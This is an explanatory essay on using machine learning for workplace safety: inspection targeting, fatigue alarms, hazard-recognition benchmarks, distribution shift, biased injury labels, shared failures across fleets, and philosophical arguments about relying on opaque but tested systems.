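Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They trained models on a random half of the workplaces in the lottery, using data such as past injuries, hours worked and industry. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent. They ranked the other half of the workplaces by each prediction. Near the top of each ranking, they compared injuries at the workplaces OSHA had randomly chosen to inspect with injuries at those it had not. They repeated this with 250 random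 splits of the data and concluded that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

The doubling comes from a simulation. It draws on real injuries and a real lottery, which makes it far stronger evidence than a forecast from past correlations, but OSHA never used these models to choose which workplaces to inspect. A real programme could fall short if the models went out of date or employers reacted to the new rule, so the researchers checked for both. Models trained only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits when applied to those from 2007 to 2010. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-off were much more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but this higher risk did not reduce injuries at the workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, so the threat of inspection alone seems to have changed little.

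The size of the gain also depends on the method. In a 2017 version of the work, Johnson and colleagues used a different algorithm and estimated the improvement at 66%.

### How much a simple average would achieve

Most of this gain does not require machine learning. According to the paper's estimates, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Choosing workplaces by predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing them by the predicted benefit of an inspection would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

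If OSHA's programme prevented 100 injuries, the three rules would have prevented 190, 210 and 220. The first rule, a four-year average that anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet and any employer can check, accounts for 90 of the extra 120. Averaging helps because injury rates vary a lot from year to year. A firm with one bad year in twenty can reach the top of OSHA's list after it has fixed the problem, while a firm with four bad years probably still has a problem.

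In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, Johnson and colleagues urge OSHA to adopt these methods and put the largest gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. If that gain divides in the same proportions, the simple average would account for about 12,000 of those workers and machine learning for the other 4,000. Choosing the simple average because it is easy to explain would leave a lot of people unprotected.

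But the 4,000 is much less certain than the 12,000. In the check on the 2007–2010 lists, the estimates for the machine learning rankings ran from about 0.6 to 1.0 injuries prevented per workplace per year, with standard errors of roughly 0.3. Estimates that imprecise can't reliably separate rules whose results differ by 10% or 15%. An inspectorate that chose the simple average would therefore be giving up a possible but unproven benefit. Conversable Economist suggests using machine learning to find out how much targeting could improve, then looking for a simple rule that achieves most of that improvement.

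The choice of target also affects which workers get protection. OSHA's lists used injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries at each workplace. Suppose a plant with 1,000 workers has 40 serious injuries a year and a workshop with 50 workers has 6. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9% at either, it prevents 3.6 a year at the plant and about 0.5 at the workshop. Under a ranking by number, the inspector goes to the plant first, even though each person in the workshop is three times as likely to be hurt. This prevents more injuries in total, but the people in most danger wait longer for an inspection. Whether that trade is fair is a moral question, and it would arise just as much if the ranking were done in a spreadsheet without machine learning.

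All these rankings also depend on what employers report. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully with the law and misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. Johnson and colleagues cite audits that found little misreporting in OSHA's survey, but they acknowledge other evidence that workers and employers underreport injuries, especially at smaller firms. A model trained on those reports would rate a workplace that hides its injuries as safe year after year, whereas an erratic inspector might visit it by chance and discover the error.

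OSHA doesn't appear to have adopted machine learning to choose inspections. In its update of the programme, the US Department of Labor (2025) still selects workplaces by written rules, although the rules now cover more than a single bad year. Workplaces can be selected for high injury rates in 2023, rising rates from 2021 to 2023, rates suspiciously far below the industry's average, or failure to report. The department's *SI Use Case Inventory*, which lists its AI systems, includes software that classifies injury reports but none that chooses inspections.

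South Korea's labour ministry and Norway's inspectorate have gone further. EU-OSHA says the Norwegian tool appears to identify high-risk companies quite precisely, but this does not show that inspecting those companies prevents more injuries than inspecting the ones inspectors would have chosen themselves.

### Finding violations and preventing harm

The Norwegian checklist study has a similar limitation, because Flogard and colleagues counted violations rather than injuries. It also shows how easily a comparison can exaggerate a system's benefit. Overall, inspectors found 6.0 violations per visit with the learned lists and 3.7 with the ordinary ones, an increase of 63%. But nearly half the visits with learned lists were to hotels and restaurants, where inspectors find the most violations, while most visits with ordinary lists were in construction. Within hotels and restaurants, the increase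 was 20%. In construction, where a missed hazard is more likely to kill, the increase was negligible, from 2.88 to 2.94.

The inspectors chose which businesses to visit with each list and knew which list they were using, so some of the remaining difference may come from their choices or from looking harder with a new tool. The system showed them its estimated probability of a violation for each item and, when it added an item, the earlier answer that had most influenced the addition, so any benefit came from a system that was not a complete black box.

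Lists produced by machine learning performed well below what tests on stored data had suggested when they were used in the field. In one such test, 32% of the items on these lists turned up a violation, compared with 18% on ordinary lists. In actual inspections, after adjusting for the mix of industries, the figures were 24% and 17%, so the advantage of machine learning was 7 percentage points, half the 14 points found in the test.

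Even if a system does detect more violations, workers' health may not improve. *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* reports that inspections increased compliance with the law in a trial in Norwegian home care. Garshol, in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, reports no statistically significant effect on workers' self-reported health or sick leave. Home care has different hazards from a building site, and a trial can miss a small effect, but finding more violations is still only the first step towards preventing injuries.

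### What fatigue alarms achieve

Trials of fatigue cameras come closer to testing directly whether a learned system can make up for a human weakness. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) summarises Australian research funded by motoring clubs rather than the device makers. The research included a randomised trial in which fleet drivers worked with and without alarms. Guardian, a camera system that detects closing eyelids, reduced fatigue events by 55%, hard braking by 48% and hard cornering by 34% when its alarms were on. Optalert, another drowsiness monitor, reduced critical drowsiness events by more than 50% and harsh braking by a similar amount. A standard lane departure warning produced no improvement.

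NRMA's summary doesn't give the number of drivers or the margins of error, so little can be concluded from the difference between 55% and 50%. The trial found that drivers with Optalert took more naps, and those with Guardian had slightly more coffee or other caffeine during their shifts. Alarms could plausibly make journeys safer by prompting drivers to nap.

However, the device counts fatigue events, not injuries. Drivers could lower a camera's count without becoming more alert by wearing glasses that hide their eyes. The fall in hard braking is better evidence because it does not depend on the camera's reading of their eyelids. Drivers who trust the alarm might also stay on the road longer, which would make each remaining event more dangerous. With 45 events left out of every 100, each would have to become about 2.2 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but only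 a count of crashes could rule it out.

Another part of the research used a closed track to test whether alarms matched bad driving. A near-crash was 27 times as likely within five minutes of a Guardian alarm. Ratios like this can mislead a buyer because they leave out the times when the alarm stays silent. A near-crash was 16 times as likely when the alarm in Subaru's factory-fitted system sounded, but that system had a false alarm rate of 33% and detected only about 10% of cases of severe impairment, so a driver should not take its silence as a sign of being fit to drive.

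A three-minute alertness test, which drivers took on a tablet before setting off, was among the simplest methods and one of the most effective. Drivers who failed went on to have around nine more lane deviations and up to 24 more near-crashes. An employer can see exactly what the test measures and act on the result before the driver is on the road. However, the test can't detect a driver who starts fresh and tires six hours later, as a camera in the vehicle could.

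The benefit of the freight company's cameras, an earlier system from Guardian's maker, depended on what people did with an alarm. Fatigue events fell by 66% once the cab began to sound a warning and vibrate the seat. The total fall was about 95% when the maker's staff also checked each event and alerted the company, so that a manager could tell the driver to rest or send a replacement.

Those results, published in 2017, are weaker evidence than the newer trial. The maker paid for the analysis, and one of the researchers had joined the company. The researchers compared different periods instead of assigning trucks at random, and the employer was already running a strong safety programme. But the extra benefit from involving managers is plausible, because a manager can change the shift of a driver whom an alarm might wake only for a moment. *Review of Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology*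 (2019), by Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, similarly recommends that companies use the technology within a wider system for managing fatigue.

A good fatigue camera very probably reduces harm compared with relying on a tired driver alone. This is a good reason for employers to buy cameras that warn drivers, and for drivers to listen to the warnings. It is a much weaker reason to let the same camera stop the engine or decide who may work, because a false alarm would then do more than irritate the driver for a few seconds.

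### What a convincing comparison would look like

Medical trials are a useful model for testing learned detectors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned breast scans either to radiologists working with AI or to the usual two radiologists without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

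The trial compared two complete ways of working, both involving people, and followed the women long enough to find out what each had missed. A safety manager who tests a camera on a building site by reviewing its alerts learns only about false alarms, because any missed dangers would be in the hours when the camera flagged nothing, which nobody reviews.

A company with many sites could test its hazard cameras much better by switching them on at a randomly chosen half of the sites, having people check a sample of the unflagged footage at every site, and comparing injuries as well as alerts. Serious injuries are rare enough that the comparison might need many sites or several years, but the sampled footage would give an early estimate of how many hazards the system misses.

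The forklift's maker could run the same kind of comparison between trucks with the brake switched on and trucks where the detector only records when it would have braked. If the driver remains at the wheel, the comparison should test whether driver and brake together hit fewer people than the driver alone. A brake that stops for only some of the people a driver overlooks can reduce that number, provided the driver stays alert and false stops do little harm. On a truck without a driver, the detector has to match a driver's whole record by itself, including when someone is crouching behind the boxes.

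## What do these systems miss about the situation in front of them?

Critics of machine learning in safety work often say that it doesn't understand context. This complaint covers several problems. The site may have changed since the model was trained, or the model may rely on a cue that worked only by coincidence in its training data. The system may never receive an important fact. The records it learned from may be wrong, or may measure something other than what the employer wants to know. Some of these problems are easy to fix, but others may have no solution.

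### When a site no longer resembles the training data

Distribution shift can make a detector more dangerous without any change to the model. Suppose the forklift's detector recognises 98% of people in high-visibility vests and 70% of people in dark coats. In the training images, 95% of people wore vests and the rest wore dark coats, so the detector caught about 97% of them (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70%). In January, half the staff put dark coats on over their vests. The detector now catches 84% of people and misses 16%, up from about 3%.

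Hatherley describes several causes of shift in hospitals, and each has a counterpart at work. New software may store patients' records in a different format, much as a redesigned accident form can change what an employer's data mean. A hospital's patients change as richer people move into the district, and a warehouse's workforce changes when agency staff arrive for the Christmas peak. People's behaviour can also change, as when a celebrity's illness makes the news and more people ask their doctors about it. Similarly, a campaign that encourages workers to report close calls could lead a model to rate a site as more dangerous just as the site was becoming safer. Hatherley adds that small changes in an image's lighting or orientation can produce badly wrong outputs, so a knock that tilts the truck's camera might cause a serious error.

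Building sites change from month to month, and there is some evidence that this affects how well models recognise hazards. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on photographs from safety inspections at more than 50 Chinese construction locations between July and November 2025. A model's accuracy in naming the hazard typically varied by 8 to 13 percentage points depending on the month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46.4% on the July images, 54.6% on October's and 47.3% on November's. October had only 66 questions, so chance could move a score by about six points, but the variation remained when the researchers compared only the types of hazard that appeared steadily throughout. A buyer who tried such a model for one month could not reliably predict its accuracy in the next.

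A model can also do well in training by relying on what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that happens to appear alongside the thing it is meant to detect. Suppose most of the training images that contain people show them at marked crossings. The stripes on the floor then predict a person almost as well as a human outline does, so reducing the model's error in training makes it depend on both. In a warehouse with no marked crossings, the model loses part of the evidence it relied on.

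Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut, because test images from the same warehouses contain the same stripes. Cui and colleagues warn that tests that ignore time and place can overestimate how well a model will work in practice, especially if it exploits stable backgrounds. Developers can check for this by holding back whole warehouses from training instead of random images. If a detector catches 97% of people in familiar buildings and 85% in unfamiliar ones, some of its accuracy in the familiar buildings depended on features specific to them. Cui and colleagues recorded the site and date of every image so that others could run such tests, but left testing on whole held-back sites for later work.

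### Facts that never reach the system

More images do not help when no camera or form records the relevant fact. A supervisor about to approve repairs inside a tank might hear from a worker that the inlet valve felt stiff again, smell a trace of solvent, and see that the contractor keeps checking the time because another client expects him at three. Software that approves permits for this work receives a form with the job, the location and ticked boxes. If a safe job and a dangerous one produce identical forms, the software must give them the same score, however good its model is.

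A database may record a missing measurement as a real value, which can be worse than having no entry at all. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues found that 91% of 14,199 pneumonia patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had either not measured the heart rate or assumed it was normal. In the same records, patients with no result for a common blood test had a lower risk of death, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

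An employer's permit database could likewise store a missing gas reading as zero, so an untested tank would look like one full of clean air. The reading may be missing because somebody was in a hurry, whereas a missing test in the hospital was a sign that a doctor was not worried.

### Learning who reports injuries

Developers who train a model to find dangerous workplaces usually label each workplace using injury reports. These labels reflect how many injuries people reported, which can differ greatly from how many occurred. Suppose one warehouse has 10 serious injuries a year, but its agency workers report only 40% of them because they fear losing shifts. A second warehouse has 6, and its staff report 90% with help from a union representative. The data would contain an average of 4 injuries a year from the first warehouse and 5.4 from the second, so a model trained on them would rank the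 safer warehouse as more dangerous.

Collecting more of these reports would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Testing the model against next year's reports wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the same people would still be afraid to report.

A spreadsheet that averages past injuries underestimates risk only at the firms that under-report them, whereas a learned model can spread the error to other firms. If firms with many agency workers report few injuries, the model may treat agency work itself as a sign of safety and lower the risk score of every firm that uses it, including those that report honestly. Developers need some labels that don't depend on workers' willingness to report injuries, such as deaths, hospital admissions or the findings of inspections at randomly chosen workplaces.

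### The model that rated asthma as protective

Accurate labels can still mislead, as medical researchers discovered in the mid-1990s. They trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

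Another model in the project learned written rules from the same data. It was less accurate than the network, but anyone could read it, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. The doctors also considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they tended to admit these patients at once, often to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma.

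The model correctly predicted what happens to people with asthma when doctors treat them aggressively, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if they didn't. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could therefore have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive. No test on held-back records would have exposed the problem, because the patients in those records had received the same care. Caruana points out that the same prediction would have been right for an insurer estimating its costs.

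The team assumed that the neural network had also learned to treat asthma patients as low risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women, like asthma patients, might have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could fix that by changing one number.

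Their caution now looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a modern additive model on the records and could see that it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, just as it did asthma. They suspect these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one. Neither had appeared in the rules of the 1990s. Caruana believes the network had learned both, though nobody could look inside it to check. The readable model was also slightly more accurate on these records than the opaque methods they compared it with.

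The case is good evidence for readable models, but a doctor still had to read the rule and know enough to find it strange. A doctor might have missed a harmful pattern that sounded plausible, and the chest-pain pattern went unnoticed for twenty years because the readable model of the time didn't contain it. Caruana also warns that deleting a troublesome variable from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained without asthma could pick up much of the same pattern from related entries, such as wheezing. He recommends keeping the variable during training and then correcting its effect in the finished model.

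When a precaution works well, a model trained on injury records can rate a dangerous job as safe. Entering a tank can kill, for example, so employers post an attendant outside and test the air. A well-run firm may therefore have almost no injuries from this work, and a model trained on its records would rate tank entry as low-risk. If a safety manager used that rating to decide which jobs could do without an attendant, the manager would remove a precaution that had kept injuries low.

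### The work that nobody writes down

Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", the version in procedures and plans, from "work as done". Suppose a procedure tells workers to cut the power to a conveyor before they clear a jam, which takes 20 minutes each time. With ten jams in an eight-hour shift, following the procedure would take more than 40% of the shift. The crew may instead clear jams with a broom handle while the belt is running. The maintenance log records ten cleared jams, and a language model that drafts a risk assessment from the log and the procedure will describe workers clearing them with the power off, which isn't what the crew does.

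Workers have good reason to keep the broom handle out of the records, since they could lose their jobs for admitting to it. Much of what experienced people know goes unrecorded even when they have nothing to hide. A rigger who dislikes the look of a lifting sling swaps it for another, and the lift goes smoothly. In the data, that lift looks the same as one in which the first sling was sound. Forms rarely have a box for an accident that somebody prevented, and the rigger might struggle to say what looked wrong. Employers therefore record failures much better than they record the skill that prevents them.

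Some of this knowledge can be recovered. A camera over the conveyor would show the broom handle, and a manager who promised not to punish anyone could ask the crew. But someone first has to suspect that the written version is incomplete.

### Can engineers build practical judgement into a machine?

Wood and Rebera argue that machines lack something that better records could not supply. They write mainly about soldiers, but intend the argument to apply to other dangerous work:

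1. Rules have exceptions, and people in dangerous situations have to recognise them.
2. Recognising an exception is more than applying a further rule, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.
3. Engineers can't build a capacity into a machine if nobody can codify it, meaning set it out as explicit rules. If people could codify this one, they would probably have programmed it already.
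4. Machines therefore lack practical judgement, which people can develop through training and experience.

Wood and Rebera stress that something important can make people stop even when they are not looking for it. They give the example of a weapon system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses that he is bathing, which might make a human attacker hesitate. On a building site, a foreman might postpone a lift that satisfies every rule because the crane driver has just had bad news from home.

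The third step of the argument is the weak one. It holds for software such as DL E&C's heat alarm, whose rules somebody had to write, but learned detectors recognise people in photographs without such rules. Wood and Rebera are also not firm enough on this point to support the argument. They contend that AI systems can't have such insights, but then say that people are extremely good at noticing what matters whether or not AI systems can do it.

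Even so, a model can learn a pattern that nobody has codified only if its examples contain it, and the foreman's reason for postponing the lift is in no dataset. Exceptions are also rare. If one lift in 10,000 calls for an exception, a model that never makes one is right 99.99% of the time, so the failure barely affects its accuracy score. General-purpose language models have narrowed this gap because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about people as well as cranes. Such a model might well advise waiting, but somebody would first have to tell it about the driver's bad news.

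Judgement also includes deciding how much a consideration matters, such as whether a slightly safer lift is worth an hour's delay. Training examples can show what managers decided in the past, but not whether those decisions were right.

People's judgement has limits too, as the evidence on fatigue and on inspectors' checklists shows. Wood and Rebera accept this and treat judgement as a resource that tiredness and overload use up. In their view, a commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement. If she has delegated anything, she should finish the day with almost none left, because any surplus would mean she had delegated too much. This rule would be bad for a shift supervisor, who needs some judgement in reserve in case there is a gas leak near the end of the shift. Their account of judgement as limited is more useful than the rule they draw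 from it. If a detector monitors the aisle all night, a tired supervisor may have more attention left for whatever the detector can't detect.

### How well current models recognise hazards

The construction test by Cui and colleagues gives some idea of how well models now use context. In one part, a model had to choose the main hazard in a photograph from four options. The three wrong options were ones people often confuse with the right one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 55.8% over 2,200 questions, compared with 34.3% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and about 25% for guessing. In the other part, models had to describe the hazard in their own words or say that there was none. Qwen3-VL-Plus did best, correctly judging whether a hazard was present in 79.9% of 1,114 cases.

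Models did better when the danger involved a distinctive object, as with temporary electrical equipment or hoisting, than when it depended on a small difference between two scaffolds or on a rule that the picture doesn't show. This is consistent with models being more reliable at recognising objects than at working out how a site should run.

The models also made different kinds of error. Kimi K2.5, which had the highest overall score, failed badly on 304 of the 1,114 descriptions. In about half of these it described a plausible hazard that didn't match the experts' assessment, and in 31% it raised a false alarm about a safe scene. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, failed badly on 495, and 71% of those were misses in which it typically called a dangerous scene safe. An employer who chose the smaller model to save money would get fewer needless warnings, but the model would often miss real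 dangers.

In all but one of its 304 bad failures, Kimi had not detected the hazard correctly. When models did detect a hazard correctly, they usually described it acceptably. A manager who reads fluent safety advice about the wrong hazard therefore gets little warning from the writing that the advice is wrong. The advice about rupture disks posed the same danger.

The scores probably understate how well these models would do in ordinary use, because the researchers selected images that had confused another model. When reviewers rechecked 60 of the hardest errors, they kept the original answer in 78% of cases, so some of the errors were debatable. The researchers did not compare the models with inspectors, who might also find the questions hard. The best models now available are newer than any of these and would very likely score higher, but it is less clear whether they have learned the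 unstated rules of a building site.

Progress on missing facts has been more visible, because newer systems can ask for them. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing patients, and the company publicised the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains the test. The system or a doctor starts with a short case summary and has to request everything else, including medical test results, from a second model that acts as gatekeeper and reveals only the findings requested.

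According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors worked alone, although a hospital would normally involve specialists in cases this hard. The study did not measure whether patients' health improved.

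Software that approves work permits could use the same method. Before approving work inside a tank, it could ask who tested the air, when, and what the reading was, so that a blank entry would not be treated as a clean result. But the medical gatekeeper answered from a completed case, while on a site the answers might come from a contractor who is short of time. The system would also need to include the smell in its questions.

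An earlier study in *Science* tested an OpenAI model on the cases of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) reports that the model worked from text alone, while doctors also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The machine learning professor Gustavo Carneiro notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

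Current models can reason about a situation at least as well as many professionals when they are given a good written description of it. In the emergency cases, someone had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. A safety system often has to work without that person, from a camera image or a hastily completed form.

### When every machine has the same flaw

Any of these failures can occur at many sites at once if the sites use the same model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The company should expect 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure a day. If the machines instead share one flaw that has a 0.001 probability of disabling all of them on a given day, the expected number of failures is still 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 a day.

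| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 10 or more failures in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most failures likely in ten years | Rarely more than 7 in a day | 1,000 in a day |

With independent failures, the company would wait about 25,000 years, on average, for a day with ten failures. With the shared flaw, it has a 97% chance of losing all 1,000 machines at least once in ten years. For most of that time, its record would look better than that of a company with independent failures, because nothing would fail on 999 days out of 1,000.

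When many failures happen on the same day, the total harm usually grows faster than the number of failures. A company can replace one broken gas detector from the storeroom and send one injured worker to the nearest hospital, but it doesn't keep 1,000 spare detectors, and the hospital has a limited number of beds. If each failure did the same harm regardless of how many others happened that day, the two companies would be equally dangerous.

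People can share errors too, for instance if a whole industry trains its workers from the same faulty manual. But workers differ in how they apply the manual, and a few will ignore it, while copies of one model with the same settings give the same output for the same input.

Buying detectors from two suppliers has limited benefit because both are likely to miss some of the same people. If each detector misses 5% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only 0.25% of the time. If they tend to miss the same people, the figure could be as high as 5%. Cui and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to be weak on the same types of hazard. Letting each site retrain its own copy would add some variety, but trucks would then behave differently from site to site.

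Employers can limit the damage by introducing updates gradually. If a company installs a new version on 50 of its 1,000 trucks for the first month, a flaw that appears in that month can disable only those 50. But a June trial would miss a flaw that appears only in low winter sun, and by December every truck would have the flaw.

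## Is proven reliability enough to justify relying on a system nobody can explain?

People rely on plenty of things they can't explain. Few airline passengers know how an autopilot works, but they assume that an engineer somewhere does. Even the developers of the forklift's detector can't explain its individual scores, but tests might show that it almost always recognises a person. Philosophers disagree about whether such results justify relying on a system, or whether somebody must also understand how it reaches its outputs.

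### What computational reliabilism requires

Computational reliabilism is the view that relying on an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true, in the sense of being adequate for the purpose at hand.

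Nobody has to trace an algorithm's calculations to justify relying on it. Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

Reliability in this sense is a tendency rather than a past record. A detector may have a perfect record in an empty warehouse, but nobody knows from that record what it will do when a person appears. Durán therefore looks for "reliability indicators", which are reasons to expect true outputs, and sorts them into three types.

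Technical performance covers how well developers built, tested and maintained the algorithm, including whether they tried it on cases unlike the training data. Durán gives the example of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no separate mechanism to prevent an overdose if the software failed. Anyone who knew these facts had reason to distrust the machine, even without understanding its calculations.

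Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether developers base the algorithm on established knowledge and advice from people who know the field. The forklift's developers might ask engineers how far a loaded forklift travels before it stops, and ask drivers where pedestrians tend to step out.

The last type, the social construction of reliability, means scrutiny by other people through debate, testing and attempts to repeat the results. For example, an AI system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team that proposed it accepted that their suggestion held only under certain conditions. A forklift's maker could invite similar criticism by letting drivers and outside testers try to make the detector fail.

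Durán holds that no single indicator guarantees reliability, and admits that his theory, computational reliabilism, does not yet settle how to rank indicators when they conflict. If a detector passes every test but an employer's experienced drivers distrust it, the employer cannot yet use the theory to decide whether to rely on it.

### Why a high accuracy score is not enough

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. Given one random photograph from each group, the network would give the higher "criminal" score to the one from the second group about 95 times in 100. This is a ranking score, though Durán describes it as the network being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned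 the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. The original network had therefore found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

That difference may have nothing to do with crime. If people in one set smiled more often, for example, the network could have sorted the photographs by their smiles. Durán objects that facial traits cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, however well a network sorts photographs. Wu and Zhang's categories had no connection with research on why people commit crimes or how the law decides who counts as a criminal. The network did well on some technical measures but lacked the other kinds of support.

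An employer could make the same mistake with a model that uses photographs of workers' faces, taken at the site gate, to predict who will have an accident. The model might score 95% because the night shift has more accidents and the gate camera takes darker pictures at night. If the employer used it to decide whom to keep off dangerous jobs, it would be selecting workers by how dark their photographs were.

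Durán's definition is also too weak on its own for safety work. In the earlier forklift example, a person was in the truck's path in 100 of 10,000 moments. A detector that always reported an empty path would be right 99% of the time and would never brake for anyone. Durán's indicators would catch this problem, because they include debate about which errors people can tolerate. But an employer should ask how often a detector makes errors that can kill someone, and give almost no weight to its being right most of the time.

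### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain, and that it often should. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. For about half a century they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods, and are still uncertain why it works.

Doctors who trusted plausible explanations have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. More of them developed cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

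London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when it reduces accuracy, because lower accuracy leads to missed diagnoses.

London and Caruana draw different lessons from the model that rated asthma as protective. London thinks the mistake would have been using the model for a decision nobody had tested it on. He would restrict each system to the exact decision it has been shown to make accurately, whether or not people can understand the model.

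This identifies the mistake correctly, but to test the model on the decision about whom to send home, doctors would have had to send some patients with asthma home and see how many died. The doctors who read the rule found the problem without putting anyone at risk.

London does not apply his argument to every field. Structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, so it is reasonable to expect an explanation from them. Some workplace safety decisions are similar. Engineers can calculate whether a trench wall needs support or a relief valve is large enough, and an opaque system that contradicts their calculation deserves suspicion. Other decisions depend on predicting which driver will fall asleep or which workplace will have a fatal accident next year, and nobody has a comparable theory for making those predictions. London's comparison with medicine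 is much more persuasive for these decisions.

### How far a model resembles a drug

An aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule as it did 50 years ago, so an old trial is still evidence about a new packet, but a detector can change with every update. Hatherley notes that adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate, and that even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. He also describes "continuous updating", in which developers keep feeding new data back into the model. If a forklift's detector were updated this way, the version that passed the test might be replaced before the truck reached a warehouse.

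Evidence that a model is reliable at one site can also be misleading at another. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs closely matched local doctors' best judgement. This shows that a hospital could not assume Watson's success elsewhere would carry over, although the doctors could have been wrong where they disagreed with it.

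Doboszewski and Elder describe a clearer failure in cosmology. Researchers trained a model on galaxies from simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations could not make the estimate for galaxies from another. The two sets may differ in some important way, but because the model is opaque, researchers can't easily tell what its estimates depend on.

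Drugs vary in their effects too, and doctors often treat patients unlike those in the trials. But doctors can at least watch a patient and stop the drug if something goes wrong, whereas a pedestrian whom the detector misses may be hit before anyone can correct the error.

The comparison with drugs is strongest if an employer treats each version of a model as a new drug. The supplier would freeze the version, test it at sites like the employer's, and test again after any update. London asks for something similar, including regular audits and trials that compare the system with current practice. Retesting software on stored images is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial, but the images show only situations that somebody has already recorded, so good results on them can't replace tests in a working warehouse.

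### What a good average can hide

Reliability is an average over many cases, so it may not apply to the case a worker faces. Suppose a fatigue camera correctly judges whether the driver is fit to continue on 95% of trips. Drivers without thick glasses make 90% of the trips, and the camera is right on 98% of those. For drivers with thick glasses, it is right on only 68% (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%), and that is the more relevant figure for a driver who wears them. If she is also driving into low sun, the relevant figure may be lower still, but the supplier may have tested only a dozen trips like hers. Narrowing the group to match her situation leaves fewer test trips, which makes the camera's reliability harder to estimate.

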